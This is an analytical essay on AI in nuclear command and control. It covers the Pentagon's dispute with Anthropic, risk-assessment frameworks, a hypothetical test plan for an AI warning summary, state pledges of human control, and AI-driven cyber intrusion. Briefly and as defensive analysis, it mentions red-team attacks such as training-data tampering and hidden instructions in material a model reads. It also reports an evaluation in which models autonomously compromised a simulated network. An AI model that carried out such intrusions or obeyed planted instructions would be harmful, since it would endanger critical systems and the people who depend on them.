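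This argument justifies letting the Pentagon reject a supplier's terms, but not punishing the supplier for offering them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract. Amodei had offered to help with the handover and agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its model fails. In January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument deserves a good deal of weight on autonomous weapons, because a developer sees many failures that customers such as the Pentagon never see. But Anthropic cannot see how Claude performs on classified work, where the Pentagon runs its own tests.

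The argument is much weaker for mass surveillance, where the main danger is that the model would work well. Amodei did give a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But knowing a model's faults gives a company no special authority on how much a government should know about its citizens, although the company can still refuse to take part.

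Competition also limits what one company's refusal can achieve. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. Anthropic's stand drew attention to the two uses, but its main practical effect was to change who supplies the Pentagon. Congress could set a surveillance limit that applied to every supplier and that no secretary could waive. For weapons, the Pentagon could require each developer to hand over its records of known failures along with the model. That would inform officers of those failures without giving the developer a veto over how the model is used.

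## Assessing and limiting AI in nuclear command

Pentagon policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people, whatever a contract with an AI company allows. AI could still help with much of the work leading up to that decision, such as detecting launches, passing messages, guarding networks and drawing up plans. Researchers have proposed ways to judge which of these uses are acceptable, and several governments have promised to keep people in control. Very little is public about what AI, if any, nuclear command systems already contain.

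### What outsiders know about current use

Computers have been used in nuclear command since the Cold War. Early-warning systems were partly automatic. Saltini (2025) writes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that rule-based software also helped with missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders. Software that learns from data brings different risks, and public information about it is patchy.

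American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a June 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. For communications, officials have mostly described possible uses. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, said that AI could speed up data sharing with allies.

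Scharre and Depp (2026) mention in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command networks. But they judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

Planning and targeting are harder to assess. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Cotton's successor called AI "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because it helps to interpret "vast data streams". This is consistent with Scharre and Depp, since a command can rely on AI to sort data while the Pentagon gives other uses priority. But the commander didn't name any system, so outsiders can't tell whether those streams include the warnings a president would see.

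Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report that no autonomous nuclear weapon system appears to be in operation, although former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Some of the better-documented uses of AI have little to do with launching weapons. For example, the agency that maintains American warheads uses AI to model how they age.

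The evidence for Russia is much thinner. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its missile forces, said in a December 2024 interview that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He added that nobody had fully worked out AI even for some routine operations. Western studies of Russian experts suggest a similar view, but Karakaev's remarks are not formal policy, and "currently" leaves room for change.

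China is building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, and a retired officer of its missile force has said the country could retaliate before enemy weapons land. Su and colleagues found nothing that directly linked AI to this effort, which may reflect secrecy as much as restraint. In China, NC3 refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American term also includes planning and decision-making, so a Chinese and an American official could both truthfully say that their NC3 contained no AI and mean different things.

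### Competing ways to judge the risk

Researchers disagree sharply about decision support. NTI rated it relatively low-risk in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting at which more than 60 specialists sorted the nuclear uses of AI into eight functions. They thought research and development might be fairly safe but decision support could pose extreme risks.

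Part of the disagreement comes from the label "decision support", which covers both a program that calculates a missile's time to impact and a chatbot that recommends a response. A ranking of uses is a helpful first filter, but good and bad software for the same use get the same grade. The ranking works best at the extremes, where the software's quality would hardly change the grade. NTI also wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, such as a nuclear-armed drone that picks its own target, until the technology is better understood.

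Saltini prefers to assess a model by its characteristics, its place in or near nuclear command, and the amount of human control and backup around it. By these criteria, the same model can be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. A model that tends to hallucinate could miss a real missile or report one that doesn't exist, but Saltini thinks this tendency could be useful in wargames, where strange scenarios are good practice. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* laid the groundwork for this kind of assessment by comparing the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises.

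Su and colleagues look beyond the software to relations between states, asking how AI affects nuclear command, the safety of each side's retaliatory forces, and conventional weapons that could threaten either. Ukraine's AI-guided drones, for instance, have damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, a danger that an assessment of Russia's command software alone would miss.

The Federation's 2025 memo comes closest to a test plan. It proposes tests for false output, for the way people use the system, and for security. Applied to the same tool, an AI summary of warning data, the five approaches would probably give different verdicts:

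| Approach | What it examines | Likely verdict on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | Type of use | Relatively low risk, as decision support |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 meeting | Function | High risk, because it merges warning data and informs leaders |
| Saltini | Model, location and human checks | Risky if a language model writes it and officers have no other source |
| Su and colleagues | Effects on deterrence and rivals | Risky if it encourages launch on warning |
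| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 memo | Test results | Unknown until someone tests it |

### Testing a warning summary

Suppose a language model reads satellite detections, radar tracks and intelligence reports, then writes a short summary for the officers who would alert the president. Under the memo's framework, the model would go through three kinds of test. The numbers below are invented.

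The testers begin with confabulation, the memo's word for hallucination. They run the model on realistic warning data and count the statements that the data do not support. A model that writes a summary every ten minutes produces about 52,600 a year. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, officers would read about five false launches a year if each error were a launch that no sensor had detected. To be 95 percent confident of fewer than one a year, testers would need about 158,000 summaries without such an error. Software could do most of the checking by comparing each reported launch with the sensor log. The memo warns that public benchmarks are not enough, because the test data must resemble real warning data. Such data may be highly secret, which limits who can check the results.

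Next, the testers watch people use the summaries in realistic conditions, when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Suppose 60 officers read 20 summaries each, and the testers have put a false launch in two of every 20. If the officers miss 30 of the 120 false launches, or a quarter, then at that rate they would miss one or two of the year's five. The real number would probably be higher, because people become less watchful when a machine is nearly always right, and only one summary in 10,000 would be wrong on duty, compared with one in ten in the test.

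Tired officers also make mistakes without AI, so a comparison group should work from the raw data. Testers should time both groups. At the 2026 meeting, one panellist pointed out that slowness can be useful in a nuclear crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. The tool has made things worse if officers with the AI summary raise the alarm four minutes sooner and are wrong more often.

For the security test, a team plays the enemy and tries known types of attack, such as tampering with the training data or hiding instructions in material that the model reads. The team records how the model and the officers behave. A poor result need not end the project. For example, the designers might stop giving the model intelligence reports and leave it only sensor data, so that an enemy would have fewer ways to influence it.

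The memo gives the job of assessment to the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command. It would also add the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the departments responsible for the arsenal. It sets no standard for deciding whether the results are good enough. A reasonable minimum would be that officers make fewer serious mistakes with the summary than without it. Strategic Command knows the working conditions best, but it would be judging a tool for its own use, so an outside body should at least see the results.

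### What the tests would miss

A summary can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. During the Oko alarm, one of Petrov's best clues was that ground radars had detected nothing after several minutes. A model that accurately reported five launches from the satellite data but omitted the lack of radar detections would pass a test for confabulation. Testers would also have to list the facts an officer needs in each case and count how many the summary leaves out.

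The same gap allows a wrong threat model to go undetected. Suppose the AI model writes that the early departure of three enemy submarines is consistent with preparations for an attack, when the enemy sent them out because it feared one. Comparing this statement with the sensor data reveals no error, because the submarines did leave early. Testers could look for this fault by giving the AI model pairs of cases with the same movements but different causes and checking whether it mentions both explanations. Su and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem than the memo does, because they treat misinterpretation between rivals as a separate risk, but they offer no test for it.

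The memo's discussion of training data concentrates on sabotage, but data that no one has tampered with can also mislead. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that because real nuclear crises are so rare, a system may do well in simulations and struggle in real operations. If the planners who wrote the training simulations also write the test, they will probably repeat their own assumptions about the adversary. Planners from an allied country, or retired diplomats who have dealt with the adversary, could write some of the test cases.

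Failures that combine across systems need their own test. Cotton said researchers should map the "cascading" risks that AI could bring to nuclear decisions, but the memo's three tests each cover one system. A second model might use the summary to rank possible responses. If testers give it 1,000 correct summaries, it might rank the responses sensibly every time. But if a summary in service reports a launch that never happened, the second model will treat the launch as real and produce a well-argued list of ways to retaliate. Only a test that runs from raw sensor data to the list of responses would show this.

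Saltini's question about backups covers part of the problem if assessors also check whether the backup depends on the same model. The Federation of American Scientists also warns of "function creep". A few years after a model is approved to predict which missiles need repairs, planners might use it to choose which ones to rely on in a war. Nobody would test it again unless its approval applied only to the original use.

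### What states have promised

By October 2025, at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states had officially affirmed human control in some form: the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Russia would be the sixth if Karakaev's interview counts as an affirmation. In India, the published calls for human oversight have come from retired officers and academics.

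The wording matters more than the count, because some promises cover only the final decision and others cover the information behind it.

| Commitment | Key words | Would it cover an AI warning summary? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
| United States and China, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
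| US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those with AI | Yes |

A president who ordered a strike after reading a summary that falsely reported a launch would have fully complied with the American-Chinese wording. The order would also comply with section 1638, a statement of policy that the use of AI in strategic deterrence should not compromise the principle of human action, because that section concerns what happens after the president has decided. A bill that members of Congress introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring the use of federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", but it also concerned launching and would not have affected the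 summary.

The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitment cover much more. But the governments have not said which actions count as critical, or what involvement means. If an officer glances at the summary and forwards it, a government could say a person was involved. A more precise promise would be that nobody passes a warning to a leader until an officer has checked it against the original sensor data.

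The Arms Control Association worries that faster operations could weaken oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. A president in a crisis chooses from options that staff prepared long before. If a model helped draft those options and left out a limited or delayed response, the president would have full control over the choice but a poor set of options.

Some states without nuclear weapons also dislike the principle, because they fear it might legitimise nuclear attacks ordered by humans. An early version of an American declaration on military AI, from February 2023, included similar language on human control, but the United States dropped it because of this concern while seeking other countries' support. However, Pakistan, France, Britain and the United States endorsed a similar sentence at an international summit on military AI in 2024.

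### The UN vote and the treaty review

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report voluntarily, and "without prejudice to national security", on how they carry out those policies.

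The vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS reports their reasons. Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how states run those systems.

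These votes are poor evidence that the states reject human control. France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it takes note of their policy. The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the text mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. But governments that want to keep their options open also have reason to avoid a promise that covers every command system.

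The United States objected more broadly to international rules on AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that this resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. France and Britain did not oppose the general resolution.

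The next opportunity was the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The second draft of its final document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. The third draft dropped those words and referred only to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, as Hassan Elbahtimy noted in *One Day To Go*. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the earlier language on AI.

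The conference then failed for other reasons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe an impasse between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. On 22 May the conference president announced that there was no consensus, making this the third review conference in a row to end without one. The next is due in 2031. Agreement would have changed little for AI, because the promise of human control had already been dropped from the text.

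### Whether anyone can check

Saltini sees no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Inspectors can count missiles, although New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Software is much harder to verify, because a state could show inspectors one version and install another the next day, or change a single setting so that a launch no longer needs approval. The state would also have good reason to keep inspectors out, because evidence that convinced them a person was in control might also show them how to disrupt the network.

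Remote observation doesn't solve the problem either. American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter in 1984 but did not understand what it had seen.

A promise that nobody can check should therefore change a rival's mind only slightly. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has automated its launch decision. They expect a state that has done so to promise human control anyway 80 percent of the time, and one that has not to make the promise 95 percent of the time. After hearing the promise, they should lower their estimate from 20 percent to about 17:

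(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The promise may have more effect inside the country that makes it. An engineer ordered to remove an approval step can point to a published policy, and a legislature can ask whether the armed forces are following it.

States could also tell each other, without opening their networks, how many people must confirm a warning and from which independent sources. Su and colleagues suggest that states could discuss which features of AI they find most destabilising. They also propose an early ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons so that no state could evade it by relabelling them. Software that ranks a president's options is harder for other states to detect than a crewless submarine, because it leaves no physical trace.

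There is some precedent for sharing safety methods. Su and colleagues point to past cooperation on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. States could similarly exchange methods for testing AI summaries while keeping their warning data secret.

### Intruders in the network

Human control offers little protection if an intruder has changed what the human sees. An officer could follow every rule, check the summary against the sensor data and still be wrong, because both came from a network the intruder had entered.

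AI models are getting better at such intrusions. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. They did so without human help in every run they completed, and carried out original security research along the way. The institute had hardened the network and not planted any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

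The institute reported test conditions that favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. By contrast, states design nuclear command systems to be isolated, according to RSIS, and staff would presumably be looking for intruders. The institute's result therefore does not show that a model could break into such a system.

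It does show how fast these skills are improving, since no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network before April. If an average run cost about as much as the median one, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts. Defenders of a live network would notice many of those attempts, but an attacker could aim them at less protected related targets, such as a contractor or a system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists notes proposals to use commercial systems in future American nuclear command, which would make its networks more like commercial ones.

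An intrusion could be dangerous even if it changed nothing in the network. Su and colleagues describe talks between Chinese and American experts who identified three problems: spying on nuclear command networks, attacks on dual-use systems that unintentionally affect nuclear forces, and outsiders who try to provoke a war between two states. A state that finds an intruder in its warning network may be unable to tell a spy from someone preparing to disable the network before an attack. Once such attacks cost hundreds of dollars, many more groups could be responsible, and officials who already expect an attack may blame the rival they fear most.

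Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws first, and the 2026 meeting's report lists this among the less risky uses of AI. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, because staff have to check that each fix does not break the warning system. If AI tools found 100 flaws and staff could safely fix ten a month, fixing them all would take ten months. Disconnecting a commercial tool that the system does not need would remove all of that tool's flaws in a day.
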